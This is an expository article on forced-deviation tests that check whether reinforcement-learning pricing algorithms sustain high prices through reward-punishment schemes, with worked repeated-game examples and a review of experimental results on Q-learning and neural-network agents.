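# Testing whether agents sustain an outcome by reward and punishment, using forced deviations

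## What a forced deviation is meant to show

A forced-deviation test is an experiment on agents that meet repeatedly, such as two pricing programs in the same market. The experimenter lets the agents settle into their usual behaviour, overrides one agent's action for a set time, and tracks how they all behave afterwards. The impulse response is the path of prices or actions after the override, measured against the path without it. Economists use the test to find out whether pricing algorithms that arrive at high prices are colluding, and most of the work on it concerns pricing games. The same question arises wherever agents keep to an outcome that each is free to leave, such as steady cooperation.

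Suppose there are two markets with two firms in each, and all four firms charge the same high price in every period, forever. In the first market, each firm would respond to a price cut with a cut of its own, and each keeps its price high because undercutting would lose it more later than it would gain at once. In the second, either firm could undercut the other and keep the extra customers, because the other would go on charging the high price, but neither has tried a cut and found this out. The price records of the two markets are identical, however long they run, because the markets differ only in what the firms would do after a price cut, and no firm ever makes one. A forced deviation imposes a price cut so that the response can be observed.

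### One price record, many strategies

The theory of repeated games has terms for describing this difference. In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-round game many times, and in the simplest case each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of next round's profit relative to this round's. A profit of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next round and δ² if it comes the round after, and a constant profit π earned every round from this round on is worth π/(1 − δ) in total. When δ is near 0, future profit counts for almost nothing. When δ = 0.95, a constant stream of future profit is worth 19 times this round's profit.

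A strategy in a game played once is a single move, but in a repeated game it is a sequence of rules, each of which may depend on what happened in earlier rounds (Rubinstein, 1979, *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*). Abreu (1988) describes a set of strategies as an initial path of play and a punishment path for any deviation from it or from a punishment already under way. Each set of strategies generates exactly one path, as *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shows formally, but many different sets of strategies can generate the same path. Situations that normal play reaches are called on path, and all others are called off path.

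Many different pairs of strategies can produce the same record of high prices. Suppose two firms can each charge a high or a low price and remember only the last round. There are four possible last rounds, so a strategy is a list of four prices, one for each. This gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Eight of the 16 strategies prescribe the high price after a round in which both firms charged it, so any of the 64 pairs drawn from those eight will charge the high price forever once both firms have started to. The 64 pairs differ only in the prices they prescribe after the other three possible rounds, which no longer occur in normal play.

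Economists use the word collusion for only some of these pairs. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it as the use of strategies that embody a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for abiding by the high-price outcome and punishes it for departing. High prices alone do not qualify, because firms could also raise prices above the competitive level by lobbying the government for a price floor, without any scheme between them. Harrington's definition hinges on the causal link from a firm's price today to its rivals' prices tomorrow. He compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty must be severe enough to make a price cut unattractive, and it must be credible, meaning that the other firms would find it in their own interest to carry it out.

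With human managers, that link is hard to establish. Harrington gives the example of two firms that regularly match each other's price rises. Their costs may have risen together, or one firm may have invited the other to collude, and economists can seldom tell which from the data they usually have. A pricing algorithm's strategy, however, can in principle be observed, and Harrington's proposals for competition law are based on this difference. An outsider can give the algorithm a price history that never occurred and see what price it sets.

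In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) forced trained algorithms to cut their prices and saw a price war followed by a gradual return to high prices. They wanted to know why firms with high prices do not cut them. Either the firms are "missing an opportunity to increase their payoff", or a cut would be unprofitable once the rival had responded. In *Algorithmic collusion*, the same four economists (2023) call the first case spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable, and the second genuine collusion, in which a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices. Collusion must be spurious if the algorithms have no memory of past prices, because they cannot respond to a price cut, or if their discount factor δ is close to 0, because future punishment would barely affect their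 choices. Yet under some methods of exploration such algorithms still end up charging high prices.

The distinction affects whether high prices would last outside the laboratory. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, point out that if algorithms have merely failed to learn to compete, a better algorithm or a human manager would soon notice that a slightly lower price captures most of the customers, and prices would fall. High prices sustained by retaliation are not vulnerable in this way, because the other algorithms also punish a newcomer who undercuts them.

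### Ways of punishing a cut

Theorists have described several schemes that can keep prices high, and how prices behave after a deviation depends on the scheme. In the simplest, the trigger strategy of Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), firms keep to the high price until one of them deviates, then charge the Nash price forever. No firm gains by changing its own price in a single round when all charge the Nash price, so once the punishment has begun, no firm has a reason to leave it. This strategy is called grim trigger. Whether it can sustain collusion depends on the market. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, shows that when firms choose quantities, the δ needed to sustain monopoly output rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows.

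Reverting to the Nash price also limits how much a deviator can lose. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found that the most effective symmetric punishments have two phases, a stick and a carrot. In the stick phase every firm, including the punishers, earns very low profit for a time, and then all of them return to high prices. The punishers accept this because refusing to take part would restart the stick phase and delay the carrot.

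Both schemes assume that firms can see what their rivals do. Green and Porter (1984) drop that assumption in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, demand is uncertain and firms see only the market price, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival secretly raising output. If the cartel never reacted to low prices, firms would have reason to cheat, so price wars break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated. Punishment is therefore part of normal play in some markets, and a price war after a forced price cut is informative there only when compared with a run in which the experimenter forced nothing.

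### The two-price game

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, study a pricing game small enough to solve completely. Each of two firms chooses between a high price of 1.925, which is the monopoly price (the price that maximises their joint profit), and a low price of 1.473, which is the Nash price. A firm's profit in a round depends on both choices:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
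|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges high** | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| **Firm charges low** | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, the low price earns more in any single round whatever the rival does, although both firms would be better off if both charged the high price. A firm that undercuts more than doubles its sales but halves its margin, so it earns only 9 per cent more in that round.

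When does grim trigger deter that cut? Following the method of NYU lecture notes on the prisoner's dilemma, one can sort all possible histories into two kinds. If somebody has already cut, both firms charge low for ever; a firm that went back to the high price alone would earn S instead of P and change nothing. If nobody has cut, a firm that stays with the high price earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts earns T once and P in every round after that, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

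R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

The numerator is the gain from one round of undercutting, and the denominator is the drop from that round's profit to the punishment profit.

A milder rule, win-stay, lose-shift, also works. A firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last round, and the low price if their prices differed. After a cut, both firms charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price, similar to a stick-and-carrot strategy with two prices. The deviator gains T − R at once and loses R − P one round later, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), or about 0.27.

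The deviation gain puts a number on all this: it is the deviator's discounted profit after the forced deviation, minus its profit in the undisturbed run. With δ = 0.95 the undisturbed run is worth 6.75. Forcing one firm to charge low for a single round, and then letting it return to its own rule, gives these results:

| Rule that both firms follow | Rival's price after the cut | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|
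| Always charge high | High throughout | +0.030 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Low for one round, then high | −0.078 |
| Grim trigger | Low for ever | −2.147 |

All three pairs belong to the 64 with identical price records, but one forced round distinguishes them. It also shows how much the severity of punishment can vary. The same price cut costs the deviator about 1 per cent of its discounted profit under one rule and almost a third under the other.

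### The 15-price duopoly and its learners

Most of the evidence on algorithms comes from a larger version of this market, which Calvano and colleagues built for their 2020 experiments. Two firms sell differentiated products at a unit cost of 1. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [1 + exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂))]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices exchanged. Economists call this logit demand; the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The Nash and monopoly prices are again 1.473 and 1.925, with profits of 0.2229 and 0.3375 per firm, and δ is 0.95. Each firm picks from 15 equally spaced prices that run from 1.428, a little below the Nash price, to 1.970, a little above the monopoly price.

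Two indices measure where a result falls between the Nash and monopoly outcomes. The profit index is (π − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), where π is average profit per firm, so it equals 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. The price index is defined the same way for prices. Neither index measures collusion in Harrington's sense. Den Boer and colleagues observe that two firms that always charge the monopoly price would have a profit index of 1, even though their pricing rule includes no punishment.

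Cheating is more profitable here than in the two-price game because firms have more prices to choose from. Against a rival charging 1.925, the most profitable cut is to about 1.66, well above the Nash price. By the demand formula, that cut earns about 0.41 for the round, compared with T = 0.3679 for a cut to the Nash price. Grim trigger therefore requires a higher δ, which Calvano and colleagues calculate to be about 0.40. The firms' δ of 0.95 exceeds both this threshold and the one for the two-price game, so collusion in this market is possible in theory but not guaranteed.

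The firms' prices come from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that its own actions bring. In its tabular form the program keeps a table with one cell for each combination of a state s and a price a. The state here is the pair of prices from the last round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted profit from charging a in state s and playing well afterwards. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

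new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q in the next state],

where π is the profit just earned and α, the learning rate, sets how fast new experience displaces old. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state. Some of the time it explores, which means that it picks a price at random, and the chance of exploring shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Calvano and colleagues treat training as finished when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

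Two programs trained against each other form a co-trained pair. Switching off a program's learning and exploration leaves a frozen policy, a fixed list that assigns one price to each of the 225 states. Once a pair has settled on constant prices, each program uses the same entry in its list every round. Any punishment is in the other 224 entries, which are off path. The programs filled in those entries during training, partly through random trials, with about 20 per cell in the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely. The first impulse responses came from frozen policies, where researchers overrode one program for a round and let the other follow its list.

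### Four claims that a test might support

An impulse response can serve as evidence for any of four claims, which run from weak to strong:

1. The partner responds to the deviation.
2. The response makes that deviation unprofitable.
3. No deviation at all would pay.
4. The agent carries the rule to other partners.

Any response to a forced deviation rules out a pair that charges the high price blindly. But a response alone is not enough to show punishment, because ordinary competitors also respond to each other. In the demand system above, a firm that cares only about the current round does best by charging about 1.66 when its rival charges 1.925, and 1.473 when its rival charges 1.473. Such a firm lowers its price after a rival's cut even though it isn't trying to deter anyone. To count as enforcement, the response must be larger than a non-punishing rival's and must leave the deviator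 worse off.

A partner's punishment can also be real but too weak to deter deviation. Harrington illustrates collusion with per-round profits of 4 each when both firms charge high, 2 each when both charge low, and 6 for a firm that undercuts alone. He describes the rule with a one-round punishment as stable if the firms give enough weight to the future. With his numbers, however, the punishment is slightly too weak. Undercutting earns a firm 2 extra in the current round and loses it 2 in the next, so the firm comes out ahead at any discount factor δ below 1. An observer would see a clear price war after the deviation, even though the deviation was profitable. Detecting this requires measuring the deviation gain, whose sign depends on both firms' rules because the deviator returns to its own learned policy as soon as the override ends.

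Even if the deviator loses, the test shows only that the cut the experimenter chose was unprofitable. In the two-price game, den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of firms, A and B, that both charge low for one round after A alone has cut and charge high in every other situation. If A is forced to cut, the result looks exactly like win-stay, lose-shift, with one round of low prices, a return to the high price, and a deviation gain of −0.078. If B is forced to cut, both firms charge high in the next round. B gains 0.030 from a single cut and could keep undercutting forever, earning 0.3679 per round instead of 0.3375. B keeps its price high only because it has not discovered this, so the pair is not in equilibrium, although a test on A alone would have suggested that it was.

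The one-shot deviation principle, which Sivachandran and Paleja restate, offers a shorter way to show that no deviation is profitable. If no player can gain, at *any history*, by deviating for a single round and then returning to its strategy, then longer or more complex deviations are not profitable either. In the 15-price duopoly, this means checking all 225 states for both firms, whereas a forced cut from the usual prices checks only one. Alternatively, one can compute an agent's best response, the policy that earns it the most against its partner's frozen policy, and check whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. This comparison tests for a Nash equilibrium if it starts only from normal play, and for subgame perfection, which also requires the punishments themselves to be credible, if it starts from every state. Sivachandran and Paleja's own theory assumes that Q-learners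 that reach a collusive outcome have learned credible punishments of this kind. They label this an unproved assumption, motivated by the observed price wars.

The last claim is about each agent individually. The earlier claims could all hold for a pair and still reveal little about how either agent would behave with another partner. Prices after a deviation depend on both policies, and even sound punishers can interact badly. Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift firm faces a grim-trigger firm. Without a deviation, they charge the high price forever. After one forced cut, both go low. The win-stay, lose-shift firm then returns to the high price, is undercut, goes low again, and repeats this cycle forever. With a copy of itself, it would have been back at the high price after one round. Learned policies add a further difficulty, since Calvano and colleagues find that different training runs settle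 on different prices and on different behaviour off path. A program that has learned to punish departures from 1.78 may have no useful response to a rival that usually charges 1.85. Rematching tests for this by pairing an agent with a partner from a different training run. The test bears directly on real markets, where a firm's program will usually face rivals that it did not train with.

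## Running the basic test

For a co-trained pair in the 15-price duopoly, a forced-deviation test has eight steps:

1. Train the pair until it meets a stopping rule chosen in advance.
2. Freeze both policies.
3. Let the frozen pair play until its prices stay constant or repeat in a cycle, and record this undisturbed path.
4. Override one agent's price for one round while its partner follows its own policy.
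5. Return control to the overridden agent's policy.
6. Record both agents' prices and profits until the pair settles again.
7. Compute the deviation gain.
8. Go back to the undisturbed path and repeat steps 4 to 7 with the other agent.

The agents choose their prices at the same time, so the partner charges its usual price in the round of the override and can respond only from the next round. Step 8 accounts for lopsided pairs such as firms A and B in the two-price game, where a forced price cut by A loses money but one by B makes money.

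The deviation gain G is the discounted sum of the differences in the deviator's profit:

G = (π′₀ − π₀) + δ(π′₁ − π₁) + δ²(π′₂ − π₂) + …

Round 0 is the round of the override. In each round, π′ is the deviator's profit in the disturbed run and π is its profit in the undisturbed run. Once the two runs coincide, every later term is zero. If the pair settles at new prices instead, the sum also includes the lasting difference, and a constant gap of d from round n onwards adds δⁿd/(1 − δ). Dividing G by the deviator's discounted profit in the undisturbed run gives the percentage gain or loss.

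### A test worked by hand

A round-by-round calculation shows why two win-stay, lose-shift firms in the two-price game have a deviation gain of −0.078. Both firms have been charging the high price when the experimenter forces firm 1 to charge the low price.

| Round | Last round's prices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1 earns | Undisturbed profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both high | Low (forced) | High | T = 0.3679 | R = 0.3375 | +0.0304 |
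| 1 | Different | Low | Low | P = 0.2229 | R = 0.3375 | −0.1146 |
| 2 | Both low | High | High | R = 0.3375 | R = 0.3375 | 0 |

From round 2 onwards both runs are the same, so the sum has only two terms. With δ = 0.95,

G = 0.0304 − 0.95 × 0.1146 ≈ −0.078.

Firm 1 also charges the low price in round 1, although nobody is forcing it to, because its own rule prescribes the low price after a round in which the prices differed. The deviator therefore takes part in the price war. Firm 2 does much worse than firm 1. It earns only S = 0.1180 in round 0 and P in round 1, and loses about 0.328 in all. The deviation gain excludes firm 2's loss because it measures only whether the price cut was profitable for firm 1.

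### Preparing and tracking the pair

It is hard to choose a stopping rule for Q-learners because their exploration fades slowly. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the chance that a program picks a random price after t rounds is e^(−0.000004t), which is still 1.8 per cent after a million rounds. As long as one program experiments, the other is learning against an opponent whose behaviour is still changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore require 100,000 rounds without a change, and they stop any pair that has not met this condition after a billion rounds. Their pairs needed between about 400,000 rounds and several million, depending on how fast exploration faded.

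Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, used a simpler rule, training every pair for two million rounds and restarting play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. To check whether this affected their results, they trained five more pairs under the 2020 rule without restarts. In all five, the forced price cut set off a price war, prices recovered, and the deviator lost money. The simpler rule therefore did not create the pattern, but five pairs are too few to compare how often it occurs under each rule.

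Some programs never stop changing their prices, so a stopping rule based on stability can't work for them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained soft actor-critic agents, in which one neural network sets prices and another estimates how profitable they will be. Each agent draws its price from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the last round's prices, and the training method keeps the curve from becoming too narrow. Frick stopped training after a fixed number of rounds, 50,000 in the main results. During the test, each agent always charged the price at the centre of its curve, so its behaviour was as predictable as a frozen Q-learner's.

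Freezing the agents prevents the test from changing them. If learning stayed on, the partner would revise its estimates during the price war, so its response would reflect what it learned from both training and the test. Exploration would add random price cuts. A frozen pair also needs some rounds to settle before the override, since training may have ended just after an unusual price. Frick allows 50 rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso start each pair from ten random price combinations and let it settle from each.

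How long to track the pair afterwards depends on the kind of policy. Two frozen Q-learners with one round of memory have only 225 possible states, and each state leads to exactly one next state. They must revisit a state within 225 rounds, and from then on they repeat the same cycle forever. The tester can stop there and compute the rest of the infinite sum exactly.

For other agents, the tester has to choose a window. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso record 40 rounds after the override, and Frick compares 100. With δ = 0.95, the rounds beyond the fortieth carry 13 per cent of the total weight, and those beyond the hundredth carry 0.6 per cent. A window of 40 rounds is long enough for a price war that ends after six rounds, but it would understate the loss from a permanent one. For two grim-trigger firms in the two-price game, it would give a deviation gain of −1.85 instead of the full −2.15.

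### Pairs that settle into price cycles

Many pairs of agents never reach constant prices. Of the 1,000 pairs that Calvano and colleagues trained, 64 per cent ended with constant prices, 24 per cent alternated between two sets of prices, and 12 per cent went through longer cycles. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found constant prices in 60 per cent of theirs. Leaving out the cyclical pairs would discard more than a third of the sample and bias the rest, since pairs with longer cycles had an average profit index of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for pairs with constant prices.

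Calvano and colleagues keep these pairs in the sample. They force a price cut from every point of the cycle in turn, average the responses, and count the average as a single observation, so a pair with a long cycle has no more influence than any other. Each disturbed run has to be compared with an undisturbed run that starts from the same point of the cycle, because profits differ from round to round even when nobody deviates.

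A pair can also return to its old cycle out of step with the undisturbed run. Suppose two firms in the two-price game alternate between both charging high and both charging low. The experimenter forces one of them to charge low in a high round. In the next round both charge high, although the undisturbed run has a low round there, and they then alternate as before, one round off. The deviator now earns 0.1146 more than in the undisturbed run in one round, 0.1146 less in the next, and so on forever. Discounted at δ = 0.95, these differences add up to +0.056, almost twice the 0.030 it gained from the cut itself. A cut from another point of the cycle can shift the sum in the opposite direction, so averaging over all starting points removes much of this effect.

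But averaging over starting points can blur the price paths. When Calvano and colleagues plotted how responses varied from pair to pair, they used only the pairs with constant prices.

### The price wars in the original experiments

In their main test, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm in each of their 1,000 pairs to cut its price for one round. The firm charged the static best response, the price that earns the most in that round against the rival's usual price. Most of the resulting price wars ended after five to seven rounds. They cost the deviator 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, and the cut lost money in over 95 per cent of cases.

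When both firms in a pair settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, to which the static best response is about 1.60. After one firm was forced to cut to that level, its rival lowered its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. This response alone is no harsher than ordinary competition, because under the demand formula a firm that cared only about the current round would answer 1.60 with about 1.53. The better evidence of punishment is that the deviator lost money overall and that the rival cut to about the same price after a much smaller forced cut, when a firm that cared only about the current round would have charged more.

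The price wars matched neither of the classic schemes. None of the pairs played grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to exploration. After the first random price cut, two grim-trigger programs would be stuck at low prices and could escape only if both made further random moves. Programs that explore a lot therefore have to learn to restart high prices. The price wars were closer to Abreu's stick and carrot, but prices stayed well above the Nash price during the punishment and returned gradually, whereas Abreu's firms return at once. In markets with three or four firms, the price wars were generally longer and harsher.

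Calvano and colleagues also varied how fast the programs learned and how long they explored. Rivals punished price cuts under every combination tested, and profits were higher where punishment was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers regard this correlation as a further sign that punishment sustains the high prices, but better learning could also have produced both the higher profits and the harsher punishments.

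### Firms that move in turn

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion: Q-Learning Under Sequential Pricing*, applied the test to a market in which two firms take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two rounds, and the rival sets its own price in the second. Each program's only input is its rival's current price, so it has no record of how that price came about. The firms sell identical products, have no production costs, and can charge any of seven prices from 0 to 1. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices are the same.

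The incentive to undercut is much greater here than in the 15-price duopoly. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each firm earns 0.125 per round. A firm that prices one step lower takes the whole market and earns 0.222 until its rival moves. Overriding a single decision keeps the deviating firm at the low price for two rounds, and its rival can retaliate in the second.

Of Klein's 1,000 pairs, 667 reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of these shared the highest possible joint profit. Klein reports the forced deviation for those 241. The price cut started a downward spiral of prices, the deviator lost more than it had gained, and both firms returned to the monopoly price within a few rounds. Klein had selected these pairs because neither firm could gain by changing its policy, so no cut could have been profitable, and the test adds only a description of the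 punishment. Whether punishment is common among the other 759 pairs remains open.

Klein notes that in 2004 Xie and Chen used a similar override, which they called a "Nash test", to check whether pricing programs had reached a steady equilibrium.

### What averages can hide

In each of Klein's 241 pairs, prices stay low for several rounds and then jump straight back to the monopoly price. The jump comes in different rounds in different pairs, so the average price across pairs climbs back gradually after the price war.

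Den Boer and colleagues argue that the 2020 results have a more serious version of this problem. A price war in the average price does not show that most pairs had one. Suppose that after a forced cut, 60 of 100 rivals lower their price from 1.80 to 1.50 and the other 40 do nothing. The average price falls to 1.62, which looks like moderate punishment by everyone, although no rival charged that price. Plots of the spread of prices in each round do not fully solve this, because they do not follow individual pairs. The pairs with the lowest prices may change from round to round, and many different zigzag price paths would produce the same plot. Den Boer and colleagues ask researchers to define a reward-punishment scheme formally and then count the runs that satisfy the definition.

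In their own simulations of the two-price game, 41 per cent of 1,000 trained pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent grim trigger, and 3.6 per cent the low price at all times. The other 53 per cent or so played combinations that were not equilibria. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. The win-stay, lose-shift and grim-trigger pairs can account for at most 43 or 44 of those 75 percentage points, so a large part of the high pricing came from pairs in which at least one firm could have done better with a different strategy. An average response over all 1,000 pairs would have concealed these differences between pairs.

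Calvano and colleagues counted, pair by pair, the cuts that lost money. A cut usually makes money if the rival ignores it, so a loss suggests that the rival retaliated, but does not prove it. After the override, the deviator returns to its own policy in a situation it rarely met in training, and it may lose money by choosing a poor price. The test should therefore also count how often the rival lowers its price after a cut.

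Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supply the missing counts for the 15-price duopoly. They trained 1,024 pairs independently of one another, forced one firm to cut to the static best response for one round, and checked every pair separately:

| Outcome after the forced cut | Pairs (of 1,024) |
|---|---|
| The rival lowered its price | 1,013 |
| Both firms returned to their earlier prices or cycle | 1,006 |
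| They returned within five rounds | 618 |
| The cut lost money | 946 |

On average, the rival's price fell by 0.303, from 1.775 to about the Nash price, and took 4.7 rounds to return. The deviator gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards, for a deviation gain of −0.173. At a price of 1.775, each firm earns about 0.322 per round under the demand formula, so the loss is a little under 3 per cent of the discounted profit from an undisturbed run, similar to the original result.

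For this market and this type of program, these counts answer the objection about averages. The three criteria are that the rival cuts its price, that both programs return to their earlier behaviour, and that the deviation is unprofitable. Even if no pair fails more than one of them, 917 pairs, or 90 per cent, must have met all three. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rival responded in all 78 pairs where the cut made money, but too mildly to make it unprofitable. The 11 pairs in which the rival did not lower its price must therefore be among the 946 in which the deviator lost, which confirms that a loss can occur without retaliation.

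Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price war but reject the conclusion that punishment holds prices up in these pairs. They argue that prices return after almost any disturbance, including a forced price rise, that better deviations would have been profitable, and that the behaviour disappears when a program is paired with an unfamiliar partner.

### Cases without punishment

With other programs, the test often finds no effective punishment. Frick trained 100 pairs of soft actor-critic agents in the same market with continuous prices and forced each agent in turn to cut to its static best response. After 50,000 rounds of training, only 36 per cent of the cuts lost money. In those runs, the rival punished the cut for one round and prices then rose gradually. Frick's plots of individual variation confirm that this pattern did not come from averaging, but they cover only those runs.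 About 20 per cent of the other runs also contained a price war, but it was too weak to deter the cut. These figures suggest that roughly half of all cuts met with no recognisable punishment.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another method for training neural networks. Agents trained this way reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds, far faster than Q-learning and higher than the soft actor-critic average of about 0.3. But they charged high prices whatever their rival did, so anyone judging by profit alone would have mistaken them for the most successful colluders in the study.

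In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) tested deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of a Q-learner's table. Costs in their market rose at random intervals, following inflation records from ten countries. They repeated each experiment 50 times. When they forced one agent to charge the Nash price, they found no robust punishment, even though profits had stayed above the competitive level.

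### What to report

A useful report begins with a definition of punishment written before the tests. For a pricing duopoly, the definition could use the two conditions for enforcement: the rival cuts its price by more than a non-punishing rival would, and the deviation gain is negative. The report then gives the number of pairs that meet both conditions and the number that meet each one. It should count returns to earlier prices separately, because grim-trigger firms punish a cut and never return. If the experimenter tests both agents in a pair, the report should also state whether the pair passes only if the deviation gain is negative for both. Frick's 36 per cent is a share of individual cuts, so the share of pairs in which neither agent could profit from a cut may be lower.

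The distribution of deviation gains matters as much as the average. In Frick's results, the mean gain was 0.06 per cent, but the median was 0.0029 per cent and three-quarters of the gains were below 0.017 per cent. A few large values pulled the mean far above what most agents could earn from a cut.

A report also has to state its window and its formula, because these percentages depend on both. Frick takes the percentage difference in profit in each round and averages it over 100 rounds without discounting. A firm that gains 20 per cent in one round and is not punished scores 10 per cent if the window is two rounds and 0.2 per cent if it is 100. With discounting at δ = 0.95, the same firm scores about 1 per cent over any window of 100 rounds or more.

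Frick concludes that profitable deviations are typically worth only hundredths of a per cent, but even an unpunished cut is worth very little on this scale. If both firms charge 1.56, which corresponds to a profit index of about 0.3, a cut to the static best response raises profit by about 1 per cent for one round, or 0.01 per cent averaged over 100 rounds. Comparing the later loss with the immediate gain is more informative. In the pairs studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the loss was about six times the gain on average, and for two win-stay, lose-shift firms it is 3.6 times.

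The report should give the stopping rule and the prices at the time of the test. Frick repeated the test at several stages of training. The share of cuts that lost money was 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, 29 per cent after 30,000 and 36 per cent after 50,000. It was highest at the earliest stage, when prices were still close to the Nash price and there was little markup above it for punishment to sustain.

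## Choosing the deviation

Most of the tests described so far forced one agent to cut its price to the static best response for one round. But a pair of agents can respond well to this cut and badly to others, and a tester who has also tried a price rise or a lasting cut may interpret a price war differently.

### Large and small cuts

Calvano and colleagues repeated the one-round test for every possible price cut. The table below gives their average results for pairs in which both firms usually charged 1.78. The extra profit and the prices of a short-sighted rival, which cares only about the current round, follow from the demand formula.

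| Forced price | Deviator's extra profit in that round | Rival's next price | Short-sighted rival's next price | Deviator's own next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | +0.012 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| 1.66 | +0.028 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| 1.58 | +0.031 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 1.51 | +0.020 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| 1.43 | −0.005 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.56 |

The rival cuts its price by about 13 per cent whether the deviator cut its own by 2 per cent or by 20. Both then end up near 1.55, so the deviator raises its price after a deep cut and lowers it further after a shallow one. The deviator's loss hardly depends on the size of its cut. The pair's usual price also makes little difference to the rival's new price. The rival cuts by about 8 per cent from 1.66 and by about 18 per cent from 1.93, ending up between 1.5 and 1.6 in both cases.

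In a 2018 working paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues described the punishment as proportional to the deviation. In the published version, which used different learning settings, they report only that bigger cuts tend to draw harsher responses, and that the effect is small and unsystematic.

According to the theory of punishment, the response should not depend on the size of the deviation. Grim trigger and Abreu's schemes prescribe the same punishment for every deviation, and a punishment that deters the most profitable cut also deters the rest. A response that does not vary with size also rules out simple price matching, in which the rival would match whatever price the deviator chose.

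But the flat response is an average over many pairs. Calvano and colleagues report that the intensity of punishment varies from pair to pair and depends "rather capriciously" on how far prices have moved from their usual level. If each pair's off-path prices were scattered at random around 1.54, the average response to each cut would still be about 13 per cent, even though no pair followed a consistent rule. To learn whether a pair follows one, a tester has to try every cut on that pair, which takes little compute once the policies are frozen.

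Deep cuts make poor tests. A cut to 1.43 loses money in the forced round itself, so a negative deviation gain there is no evidence of punishment. After a deep cut, the rival's price of 1.54 is also milder than a short-sighted competitor's response. It is clearly harsher only after the shallowest cut in the table. A good test includes both the static best response, which is the hardest single-round cut to deter, and a shallow cut, which is the best check on whether the rival does more than compete. Their results should be kept separate, because the response per unit of price cut is about nine times as large for a cut to 1.74 as for one to 1.43.

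Where firms sell identical products, one price cut can serve both purposes, because even the smallest undercut wins every customer. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tried every possible cut in such a market. The smallest cut usually earned the most immediate profit, and the share of cuts that were profitable fell quickly to zero as the cuts got deeper.

After shallow cuts, both firms in the 15-price duopoly go below the forced price before they recover. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain as a simple drift back to the pair's resting point. Overshooting does rule out a steady drift, but a frozen policy is a list of prices that can lead to any prices after an unfamiliar round, so overshooting could also occur without any rule for punishing.

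### Forced price rises

Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and the experimenter forces one of them up to 1.93. That firm's profit for the round falls from 0.32 to 0.26, while its rival's rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The rival has no reason to deter such a move, and a rule that punishes only undercutting would not punish it.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than Nash and then punished departures from them. When the available prices extended further below the Nash price, agents could get stuck below it and punish a move back up towards it.

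Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the first result in their 1,024 pairs. When they forced one firm up to the monopoly price of 1.93 for one round, the rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then returned to their earlier level, as they do after a cut. Rivals punish a price rise a little less often and less harshly than a cut, but still much more harshly than ordinary competition would, since a short-sighted firm would respond by charging about 1.66.

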